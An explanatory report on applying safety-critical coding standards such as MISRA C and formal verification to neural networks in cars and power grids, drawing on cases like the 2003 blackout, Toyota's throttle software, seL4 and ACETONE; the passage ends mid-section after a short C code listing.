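# Formal verification and safety-critical coding standards for machine-learning components in vehicles and power grids

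## Learned components in vehicles and power grids, and the two disciplines proposed for them

Engineers apply two disciplines to software in cars, aircraft and power grids when a fault could kill people or black out a region. One is the coding standard, a set of rules on how programmers may write source code. The other is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually done by computer, that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Both were developed for programs that people write line by line. Manufacturers and grid operators now also use learned components, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. The ones that worry safety engineers are mostly neural networks. Some of these networks already drive cars with nobody at the wheel, so how far the two disciplines apply to them is a practical question.

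### What the networks do

In a vehicle, a network may detect objects in sensor data, plan a path, steer, or (in aircraft) advise on how to avoid a collision. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses networks for both detection and planning. The industry began with a separate model for each task, such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars or reading traffic lights. Waymo has since consolidated its models into a few large ones, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). No person reviews a planned path before the car follows it, but a second onboard system checks every path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes this checker as "AI-based", with reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) among its techniques. The checker is therefore at least partly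 learned, and Waymo does not say how much of it is conventional code.

The open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, from the company comma.ai, handles steering differently. A network predicts where the car should go, and further software turns the prediction into steering, accelerator and brake commands. Every command then passes through conventional firmware, written to the coding standard MISRA C, which limits how sharply the car may respond. The driver can take over at any moment by pressing the brake. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on its blog, comma.ai claims that none of the system's functional safety (its protection against harm from malfunctions) depends on the network. This claim relies on a human watching the road, so that "doing nothing is always a safe option". The firmware can prevent sudden steering but cannot keep the car in its lane. Waymo cannot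 make the same argument, because a driverless car that stops steering on a motorway is not safe.

Neural networks for aircraft collision advisories are a much-studied test case, not an example of current airline practice. The best-known ones imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft whose standard design looks up its advice in very large tables. Researchers trained small networks to reproduce the tables in far less memory, and these networks became a standard exercise for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still includes them among the benchmarks it describes. Airliners carry an older system, TCAS, which uses hand-written logic and normally leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot.

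The most established use of machine learning on the grid is forecasting demand. New York's grid operator, NYISO, combines a neural network with linear regression models to predict hourly demand in each of its eleven zones for the current day and the next six. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the Texas operator's tools, including one that forecasts how much charge the state's batteries hold and another that forecasts the demand of large flexible consumers. Both average the results of several simpler models and add an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, for some extreme weather conditions. Past examples of extreme weather are also the scarcest, so the network is used where it has the least data to support its predictions. These forecasts do not control power stations directly, since staff read them and any effect on a station passes through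 conventional scheduling software and market rules.

Predicting generator settings is closer to controlling physical equipment. Optimal power flow, the underlying calculation, finds the cheapest settings that meet demand within the grid's physical limits. It is slow on a large grid, and a trained network can approximate the answer quickly. ERCOT says its own version, which also allows for equipment failures, takes so long to compute that it has to limit the scope of its real-time studies, but it lists machine learning for this calculation only as a potential use. Great Britain's operator, NESO, appears to be at the design stage. Its document *The Volta programme* describes an architecture plan and interface mock-ups for an AI-assisted dispatch system, along with a separate project on verification and validation.

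The nearest deployed case is Optimizer Autopilot, a tool used by the Swiss national grid operator, Swissgrid. When generation and consumption diverge, Swissgrid buys control energy, meaning extra or reduced output at short notice, to hold the system at 50 hertz. Optimizer Autopilot predicts the imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for a person. It went into operation between January and May 2025, and operators regularly check its results, Swissgrid (2026) reports. The tool gives priority to the manually activated class of reserve and keeps the faster automatic class for critical situations, according to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*. According to a Swissgrid recruitment notice, machine learning models and optimisation problems are at its core. Whether any of the models is a neural network is not public.

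That arrangement fits poorly with official advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, urges infrastructure owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which a plant falls back to non-AI systems. The agencies worry that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The advice is voluntary, and no Swiss agency co-wrote it.

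A last grid use is classifying whether the grid is secure at its present loads, generator outputs and voltages, or whether one more failure would overload a line. Research on this is well ahead of practice. ERCOT lists voltage stability assessment and the classification of possible failures among the possible uses of machine learning in the power industry, but the uses it reports as deployed are in forecasting and in detecting anomalies in market data.

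### A network in one formula

The simplest useful neural network is a short piece of arithmetic:

y = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of input numbers, such as pixel values or the demand in each town, and y is the output. W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that multiply their inputs, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of numbers added afterwards. Together they are the network's weights. The operation max(0, ·) replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Engineers call it a ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and each entry it acts on is one unit. Deeper networks repeat the multiply, add and cut-off steps many times. The network is "feed-forward" because numbers pass from input to output without looping back. The cut-off turns what would otherwise be a single straight-line relation into a patchwork of straight pieces that meet at bends, and enough pieces can approximate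 very complicated functions.

In a toy grid, a cheap power station feeds a town over a line that can carry 150 megawatts (MW), and an expensive station next to the town supplies the rest. If the town needs d megawatts, the cheapest safe output for the expensive station is max(0, d − 150). This function is a neural network with a single ReLU unit, whose weight is 1 and bias is −150.

Training finds those two numbers from examples. In the usual procedure, described in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022), engineers collect measured or simulated cases with their correct answers. An optimisation algorithm runs through the cases in batches, adjusting the weights until the outputs match closely enough or time runs out, and then the engineers freeze the weights. The article calls the process an advanced form of nonlinear regression. Suppose that in the toy grid it stops at a weight of 0.98 and an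 added number of −146. At a demand of 150 MW, this network sets the expensive station to 1 MW when the right answer is zero, which is a trivial waste. At 200 MW its answer is exactly right.

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and checking the results. If demand in the town has rarely passed 200 MW, the test cases will lie below that level, where the network errs by at most 1 MW and never overloads the line. But at 300 MW, it sets the expensive station to 148 MW, which leaves 152 MW for a line that can carry 150. Every demand above 200 MW produces an overload, which more tests below 200 MW would never have revealed. The magazine article makes the same point about a network that scores 99% on a test set that lacks critical cases.

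Verification covers a whole range of inputs at once. For example, a verifier would refute the claim that the line carries no more than 150 MW for every demand from 10 to 300 MW, and would return a counterexample such as d = 300. The same claim for demands from 10 to 200 MW is true, and a few lines of algebra prove it for every value in that range, including the fractional demands that no test could exhaust. The algebra is easy with one unit, but real networks have thousands or millions of units, each with its own bend, and need special algorithms.

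### The vocabulary of the two disciplines

A coding standard bans constructs that have proved error-prone, even where the programming language allows them. The usual example is MISRA C, which the motor industry first issued in 1998 for the language C. Its 2012 edition bars recursion (a function that calls itself) and dynamic memory allocation (a program that claims memory while it runs), because either can exhaust a small computer's memory at an unpredictable moment. Software tools check many of the rules automatically. Following the rules makes code more predictable and easier to review, but does not show that the code does the right thing.

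Formal verification aims at that stronger result. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes its use on conventional aircraft software. The tool Astrée analyses C programs of up to a few million lines and proves the absence of run-time errors such as arithmetic overflows and invalid memory accesses. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, has allowed such proofs as certification evidence since the 2010s. A verifier must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier also settles every case, given enough time, with either a proof or a counterexample. Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, implies that no automatic tool can be both sound and complete for programs in general, so Astrée accepts some false alarms in order to stay sound. For ReLU networks a verifier can in principle be both, because these networks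 contain no loops and compute functions with finitely many linear pieces, but the time required is an obstacle.

Every proof needs a specification, which states precisely the property to be proved. It consists of a precondition that defines the inputs covered ("demand lies between 10 and 300 MW") and a postcondition on the outputs ("the line carries at most 150 MW"). In the verification competition that Kaulen and colleagues report, each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The penalty is large because relying on a false proof could cause serious harm.

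The usefulness of a proof depends on its specification. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine gives the example of a guarantee that a network will label as "safe" every operating point with one generator between 0 and 200 MW, another between 0 and 100 MW, and a load between 0 and 300 MW. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the network's output. It does not establish that the grid is safe at those points, and a network that labeled every point "safe" would also satisfy it.

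In safety engineering, a safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade of required rigour, set by the risk if a function fails. Industrial standards use SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. Carmakers use ASIL A to D, based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could still control the car. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 recommends development methods for each level. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The evidence can include proofs, test results, field records and the reasoning behind a design. Operators of offshore oil platforms in British waters have had to write safety cases since the 1990s.

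### Code, weights and the whole function

Whether strict rules and proof can govern a learned component is really three questions, and they have different answers.

A trained network runs on a device through inference code, which is a conventional program. In the toy grid, this code is a few lines that multiply the demand by 0.98, subtract 146 and replace a negative result with zero. MISRA C applies to those lines as it does to any others, and a tool such as Astrée could prove that they never overflow. But the numbers 0.98 and 146 are data, so the code could follow MISRA C even if those numbers were wildly wrong.

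A proof can cover the weights of the toy network, and it finds the overload that both the code review and the tests missed. Whether a proof can cover a larger network depends on the network's size, since the number of combinations of straight pieces can double with each added unit, and on whether anyone can write the specification. It is easy to specify that a line carries at most 150 MW, but there is no formula for whether an image contains a pedestrian.

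A proof about a network's outputs alone does not cover the whole vehicle or grid function. Even if the toy network were retrained until the claim held for every demand up to 300 MW, the line would be safe only if the meter read the demand correctly, the stations delivered what the software ordered, and a hot day had not lowered the line's real capacity. A proof of the whole function must therefore include a model of the equipment and the weather. In a car, the controller and the physical system also form a closed loop, because each steering command changes what the cameras record next. Small errors can then build up over many steps even when each output stays within its bounds. Waymo's 200 million miles provide statistical evidence about the whole function, including sensors and roads. This evidence supports an estimate of how often the system fails in conditions like those already driven,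 but it does not guarantee safety in any particular situation that the cars have yet to meet.

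## The argument for proof and strict coding rules

Advocates of strict coding rules and proof for learned components start from experience with conventional software. They argue that software failures in cars and power grids do more harm than society will accept, and that testing cannot show such software to be reliable enough, but coding rules and proof can. They conclude that a neural network doing the same job should meet the same standard.

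### Two failures

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. It began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines belonging to the utility FirstEnergy touched overgrown trees and shut off within 36 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators might have contained the blackout by cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron, but they did not know that the lines had shut off. Their alarm software had stopped working about 50 minutes before the first line failed, and nothing on their screens showed this. They also discounted phone calls warning that conditions were getting worse.

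Engineers at GE Energy, which made the software, needed about eight weeks to find the fault, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Two processes could write to the same data at the same moment, an error known as a race condition. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and the engineers reproduced the crash only after adding artificial delays to the code. A backup server had taken over during the blackout, but it was running the same stalled alarm program and failed 13 minutes later.

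People disagree about whether anyone could have found the bug beforehand. GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the product had run for more than three million hours without triggering it, and doubted that more testing would have helped. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed the makers of critical systems for ignoring a large body of research on robust software. Both can be right, because a test has to hit a millisecond window by luck, whereas a verifier analyzes every order in which the processes could run. Automatic tools now do this kind of analysis. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists 61 verifiers for C, 36,402 C tasks and six properties to check in the 2026 software verification competition, including the absence of data races like GE's.

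Remedies other than proof were also possible. FirstEnergy's system had no alert for a failure of the alarms themselves, and the technicians who restarted the server did not ask the control room whether alarms were working again. The official investigation put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, for poor communication, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. So the blackout is good evidence that one coding error can leave operators unaware of problems during an emergency, but weaker evidence that better code would have prevented it.

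The Toyota litigation is less clear, because nobody has identified the software fault behind any particular crash. Toyota began recalling millions of cars in 2009 over complaints that they accelerated by themselves. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. NASA's report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), concentrates on the 2005 Camry, whose engine software had more than 280,000 lines. The engineers ran several code analysers on the software and used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a simplified model, on the parts they most suspected. They found no path to a large unintended acceleration, but wrote that the absence of proof did not vindicate the system.

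The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful than NASA. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause." The U.S. Department of Transportation also quoted a NASA engineer, Michael Kirsch, who said only that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused unintended acceleration.

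Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma case, spent about 18 months analyzing the same source code with three colleagues. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe gaps that NASA had missed, partly because it had wrong information. Toyota had told NASA that the program used 41% of its stack, the memory reserved for active functions. Barr calculated 94%, not counting functions that call themselves. One of the program's 24 tasks both set the throttle and ran most of the safety checks on it. If memory corruption stopped that task, the throttle could stay open without those checks running. In a vehicle test in which this task stopped, the car accelerated for 30 seconds and no safety mechanism intervened.

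In October 2013 the jury found that electronic defects had caused a 2005 Camry to crash, killing Barbara Schwarz and seriously injuring the driver, Jean Bookout. It awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others (*Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). The next day, before the jury could set punitive damages, the parties reached a confidential settlement (*Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3 Million Verdict*, Insurance Journal, 2013). Barr had told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car wipes the evidence, but that the death of the task was more likely than not the cause. The slides and tests are strong evidence that the design had a single point of failure, but much weaker evidence about what caused the September 2007 crash.

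Safety standards accept some failures, even at SIL 4, and neither case shows that society tolerates none. The premise about harm is usable only if it specifies a tolerable failure rate, which largely determines whether testing is enough.

### How much testing a failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with the same small probability p in every hour of use, independently of the other hours. The chance that it gets through n hours of testing without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a system with rate p would survive it only 5% of the time:

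(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Conversely, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3/n on the failure probability. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate for large n.

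| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | One system, running nonstop | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (limit for SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 100 million hours (limit for SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

GE's three million hours without the bug appearing support only the claim that it would occur less than about once in a million hours. If 100 utilities ran the software around the clock, a bug at that rate would appear at one of them about every 14 months.

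Car safety is usually measured per mile driven. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so a robotaxi fleet would need to drive somewhat less than 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Large fleets can drive that far. But whenever the software changes, the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence, and developers may retrain a network every few months.

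The classic case against relying on tests is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley research centre. It considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it fails would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure, which is too little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

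Butler and Finelli also rule out fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those rates and extrapolated it. The model predicted that the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in that experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates rest on the generous assumption that the line stays straight at failure rates far below any that anyone has measured.

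The argument does not hold for systems that handle few inputs per hour of operation. A flight controller reads its sensors ten or more times a second. If a system made one decision a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing would be enough. They set such systems aside as not real-time, but power grids use them, for example to plan the next day's generation. Simulation also weakens the argument, because 100,000 simulated copies running at ten times real speed would cover three billion hours in about four months. The remaining doubt is whether the simulated inputs resemble the ones the system will meet. The toy grid's tests did not, because none went above 200 MW. The rule of three does not guard against this mistake, since it assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as real use.

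The premise about testing holds for fast controllers that must almost never fail. Where a moderate failure rate is acceptable or decisions are slow, ordinary testing can provide enough data.

### Do coding rules reduce faults?

Toyota's engine software is one of the few commercial programs for which outsiders have publicly counted breaches of coding rules. NASA used a tool that could check 35 MISRA rules and found about 7,100 breaches across 14 of them. Almost 99% of these came from three rules about macros, which are text substitutions that the compiler makes before it reads the program. This share partly reflects the tool, which mostly checked rules of this kind. Barr checked the full set of rules and counted more than 80,000 breaches.

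Such counts may not predict bugs reliably. Philip Koopman, a second expert for the plaintiffs, cited a rule of thumb in his testimony that every 30 broken rules bring on average three minor bugs and one major one, according to an account by Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of Toyota. This rule predicts about 240 major bugs from NASA's count and about 2,700 from Barr's count for the same program. Because the estimate changes elevenfold with the choice of checklist, it is a poor measure of how many bugs the program contains.

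Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen tested whether breaches of the 2004 edition of MISRA C clustered in faulty code, in two studies of embedded television software published in 2008 and 2009. They used the project's own records to find the lines that programmers had changed to fix faults. In the second and larger study, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults Within and Across Software Versions*, 10 of the standard's roughly 140 rules were significant predictors of where faults lay. Boogerd and Moonen also warned that enforcing a useless rule can do harm, because every edit made to satisfy it may introduce a new fault. Their evidence comes from a single industry and concerns known faults, so it does not rule out that other rules prevent rare and serious ones. But it undermines the idea that full compliance is itself evidence of few faults.

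A better argument for the rules is that some of them make a program possible to analyse. Without recursion, which MISRA C bans, a tool can work out the largest stack a program will ever need, and NASA notes that this check is normally simple. The Camry's software used recursion, and its stack had just 4,096 bytes. Every task could access 82% of the software's data objects, so a reviewer would have had to inspect the whole system by hand to confirm that tasks used them correctly. A stricter structure would have let a compiler catch many mistakes. The code also discarded most error codes from its operating system, which breaks another MISRA rule. Barr lists this among the reasons why the watchdog, which is meant to restart a stalled computer, could miss a dead task. A handful of rules therefore bear directly on the failure that Barr described, unlike the rules about macros, which the code broke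 thousands of times.

### What proof has delivered, and at what cost

The best-known proof about a working operating system concerns the seL4 kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave only as an abstract specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, so long as the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of unproved code work correctly. Testing had already found 16 defects in the kernel, and the proof work found another 144 in the C code.

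Writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof specific to it took about 11, or about 20 with the supporting tools and research. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need about six person-years of proof. GE's alarm routine had about a million lines, so proving it to the same standard would have taken some 700 person-years, even at that lower estimate and with effort growing only in proportion to size.

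CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built with the proof assistant Coq, closes part of the gap that the kernel proof left open. They proved that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. By Leroy's 2009 estimate, the work took about three person-years, and engineers who use the compiler do no proofs themselves. Urban and Miné point out that the theorem holds only if the source is free of undefined behaviour, meaning operations to which the C language gives no meaning. Aircraft engineers use Astrée to meet this condition, and CompCert's theorem ensures that Astrée's result also holds for the compiled program.

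Xuejun Yang and colleagues directly tested the benefit of formal proof in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs and compared the results of 11 compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs and found some in every compiler they tested. In CompCert, which is partly verified, the bugs were in parts the proof did not cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the proved part produced wrong code.

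Faults found later in verified software tend to come from false assumptions. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which run across several networked computers. All 16 came from false assumptions, mostly where proved code met unproved code. The Meltdown attack of 2018 read protected kernel memory on many Intel processors through a hardware flaw that no proof about a kernel's C code had covered. The evidence that proof removes the faults it covers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for coding rules, and the remaining risk is in the specification and the assumptions.

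By late 2026 proofs were taking less effort to produce. A proof written by a language model needs no more trust than one written by a person, because a small checking program accepts or rejects every step. Solvers already handled much of the routine work. Urban and Miné report that in one avionics project they automatically discharged 95% of the proof obligations for individual C functions. Language models can attempt the remainder, which used to need specialists. AutoVerus, a 2024 system that writes proofs for Rust programs, solved more than 90% of 150 tasks, over half of them in under 30 seconds or with at most three calls to the model. Current models are far stronger than the ones it used.

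Those savings can't be extrapolated to a whole kernel, because AutoVerus received a finished function and a finished specification and only had to prove that the function met the specification. The seL4 team also had to decide what the kernel should do, design it so that a proof was feasible, and find the facts that stay true throughout its operation. Models can help with all of this, but a person still has to judge whether the specification captures what the engineers meant, because the checker will also accept a proof of the wrong statement. In many cases, proving a well-specified function now takes minutes instead of days of expert work. For large conventional systems, the savings depend on how much of the original effort went into proving rather than deciding what to prove.

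### Extending the bar to learned components

None of this yet supports the conclusion. Proof works on the kernel and the compiler because their designers could specify exactly what they should do, and nobody can do that for recognising pedestrians. The "same bar" could mean the same method, in which case some learned components can never qualify. It could also mean the same failure rate, shown by any suitable evidence, which may be statistical for slow or moderately critical functions.

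Some researchers think proof can work for AI in general. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023) that powerful AI should write both programs and proofs, while simple trusted checkers verify them. They would also build hardware that will not run software without a valid proof, and convert what a network has learned into conventional code that people can verify. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more modular plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in that model. The certificate may give a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

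Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme on this idea, with Dalrymple as the first director. Electricity networks are among the applications the programme set out to fund. They are a sensible choice because engineers already have equations for power flow, limits for each line, and a conventional fallback if a certificate fails.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most direct criticism of these plans. Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software, but objects that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI helping to release a pathogen, nobody has a model of biology and society detailed enough to prove anything, and nobody could measure the starting conditions well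 enough to use one. Dickson doubts that AI will supply such models soon. Unlike a proof about a program, a proof about a physical device can't simply be distributed with it, because someone must keep inspecting the device to confirm that it still matches the description.

Nora Ammann, a researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI, replied to critics in 2025 that engineers have always relied on incomplete models. She argues that a useful model can be deliberately pessimistic, since it only has to include every dangerous outcome that could happen, not predict which one will. She also argues for starting in bounded domains and for stating the assumptions each guarantee depends on, so that others can examine them. This answers the charge that proof about physical systems is useless, but she concedes much of Dickson's argument. A pessimistic model of a pathogen's spread, for example, would probably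 rule out every action.

The 2003 blackout shows that the dispute applies even to power grids, where the models are good. The obvious safety specification says that no line may carry more than its rated load. FirstEnergy's three lines were at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they hit trees and failed. A dispatch network proven to meet that specification would still have allowed those loads, because the specification did not account for trees. Ammann's answer would be to lower the permitted load enough to allow for a neglected right of way, but for the line that failed at 44%, that would have left more than half of its capacity unused, and trimming the trees was cheaper.

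## What coding standards reach in a neural network

A coding standard governs source code, and much of what matters in a neural network is not source code. Engineers write training code, usually in Python, and run it on servers to produce the network's weights. They write or generate inference code in C, C++ or a language for graphics processors (GPUs), and this code uses the weights on the device in the vehicle or substation. Programmers can follow MISRA C closely in the inference code, but at best they can follow only its general principles in the training code. Almost none of the standard applies to the weights, because training sets their values and nobody writes them.

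### Which rules apply to which part

The current C edition, MISRA C:2025, came out in March 2025, according to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*. *MISRA C 2025*, from SciTools, a company that sells code-checking software, lists 223 rules, of which 22 are mandatory, 154 required and 47 advisory. A team may break a required rule if it documents why, but may not break a mandatory one. The C++ edition came out in October 2023 and is written for C++17 (MISRA, 2023). A 2026 corrigendum clears up ambiguities without adding rules, according to Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One*.

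In *The Power of 10*, Gerard Holzmann (2006) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a much shorter list, with ten rules that a tool could check. He complained that most guidelines had well over 100 rules, rarely allowed thorough checking by tools and had little effect on what programmers did. His complaint about tools is less true now, since SciTools' checker supports 207 of the 223 MISRA rules, but his ten rules are still a useful summary of what makes a program easy to analyse.

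Several of these rules suit inference code well. MISRA's 2025 edition bans recursion (rule 17.2) and dynamic memory allocation (rule 21.3), and Holzmann's second rule is "Give all loops a fixed upper bound." A feed-forward network meets all three easily because its designers fix the number and size of its layers before training, so every loop has a known length and every array a known size. MISRA's rules on number types also matter, because engineers often save time and memory by storing weights as 8-bit integers and adding up the products in 32 bits. The rules require programmers to write out each conversion where a silent overflow could corrupt the sum.

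General-purpose inference software tends to break the rules where it is most flexible. A program that can run any network usually reads the weights from a file as a block of bytes and treats them as floating-point numbers. MISRA's rule 11.3 forbids this kind of conversion between pointer types. Such a program may also pick the routine for each layer through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of code to run. Holzmann bans function pointers because they can prevent a tool from proving that the program contains no recursion. GPU code is a further problem because MISRA C++ covers the standard language, while programmers of NVIDIA's GPUs mostly use CUDA, which extends it. NVIDIA publishes separate guidelines for safety-critical CUDA code.

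There is no MISRA standard for Python, and the reasons behind the C rules mostly don't apply to training. A training run that runs out of memory costs some money and hurts nobody. The dangerous faults in training code let the run finish normally. Suppose the training script for the toy grid discarded every demand reading above 200 MW as a presumed meter error. The script would run without a warning and produce the faulty weights that overload the line.

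Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, list other faults of this kind. The camera that collected the training images may have been mounted at a different angle from the one on the car, or the training procedure may penalise a dangerous error no more than a harmless one. They propose a documented analysis of the whole training procedure, which requires engineers' judgement and which a code checker cannot enforce.

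The rules apply to the weights only in a trivial sense. If an engineer writes the weights into a C file as an array, MISRA's rules for arrays apply. Rule 9.3, "Arrays shall not be partially initialized", would catch a missing weight, but any number in its place would satisfy the rule.

### Inference code that complies

The easiest way to get compliant code for a small network is to generate it. A generator turns a trained network into a C program that runs only that network, which removes most of the flexibility that makes compliance difficult. The tool in *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) writes plain C that includes the weights as constants and depends only on the standard mathematics library. The newer tool in *A lightweight C Code Generator for Heterogeneous TinyML Systems* (2026) fills in a template for each operation. It produces code that people can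 read and edit, and leaves compilation to the chip maker's tools.

Unlike those tools, ACETONE aims at certification. The French aerospace research centre ONERA built it with Airbus and the University of Toulouse because, as De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) explained in *ACETONE*, no accepted development process for machine learning reached the levels of confidence usual for safety-critical software. ACETONE turns each layer of a trained feed-forward network into sequential C code that carries out exactly the operations in the network's description. An analysis tool can then bound the code's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on a given processor. This matters because a steering command must be on time as well as correct. Networks are well suited to such analysis because their loops run the same number of times whatever the input.

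To check that the C program computes what the original network did, engineers run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The examples in ONERA's *ACETONE* repository do this on 1,000 inputs for an aircraft collision-avoidance network and for LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Such tests don't prove that the two always match. SONNX, a working group of companies and research institutes that includes Airbus, Thales and ONERA, is trying to supply the proof. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes the approach, which is to specify each operation mathematically, write a lower-level version close to real code, and prove that this version meets the specification. Engineers can extract C from the lower-level version and use it as a trusted reference for testing faster code. If this work succeeds, it will settle whether the inference code multiplies and adds correctly,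 but it won't check the weights, which the code takes as input.

Network size limits the use of generated code. The original ACETONE ran on a single processor core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) spreads the layers over several cores, following a schedule that a solver computes in advance. The gains depend on the network. Each layer of LeNet-5 waits for the one before it, so a second core does not help until an engineer splits some layers. The board's memory still limits the size of the model, and the timing analysis accounts for delays from cores competing for memory only by adding a margin to each timing figure. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues target small and medium-sized networks, and they chose ordinary processors because they consider aviation not yet ready to use dedicated AI chips in flight.

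Cars already use dedicated chips, and their larger networks need a runtime, a program that loads a network and executes it quickly. NVIDIA's DRIVE OS, the system software for its car computers, includes a runtime called TensorRT. The German testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified version 5.2 of DRIVE OS to ASIL B under ISO 26262. The certificate covers the platform but not the network, which the carmaker supplies. A network that misses pedestrians will still miss them on a certified platform. TÜV SÜD has also certified a code generator, MathWorks' Embedded Coder, which can produce C from trained networks and other models. That certificate assumes that engineers follow a set workflow, which includes testing the generated code against the model. This testing checks that the code matches the network, even if the network itself is wrong.

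MISRA has separate guidelines for automatically generated code. It also publishes "permits", which are ready-made grounds for departing from particular rules, partly to make compliance easier for generated code. This is reasonable because many MISRA rules exist to stop readers from misunderstanding a program, and people seldom maintain generated code by hand. The rules for human programmers also change with opinion. MISRA no longer expects every function to have a single exit point, as Qt's *MISRA C 2025* notes, but ISO 26262 still encourages something similar.

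### Full coverage from one test

Conventional testing guards against false confidence by measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test has run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests have produced, so an "if" is fully covered only when tests have made its condition both true and false. Under ISO 26262, if coverage is insufficient, developers must add tests or justify the gap.

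A layer of ReLU units is a few lines of C:

```
for (i = 0u; i < UNITS; i++) {
    sum = b[i];
    for (j = 0u; j < INPUTS; j++) {
        sum += w[i][j] * x[j];
    }
    if (sum < 0.0f) {
        sum = 0.0f;
    }
    y[i] = sum;
}
```

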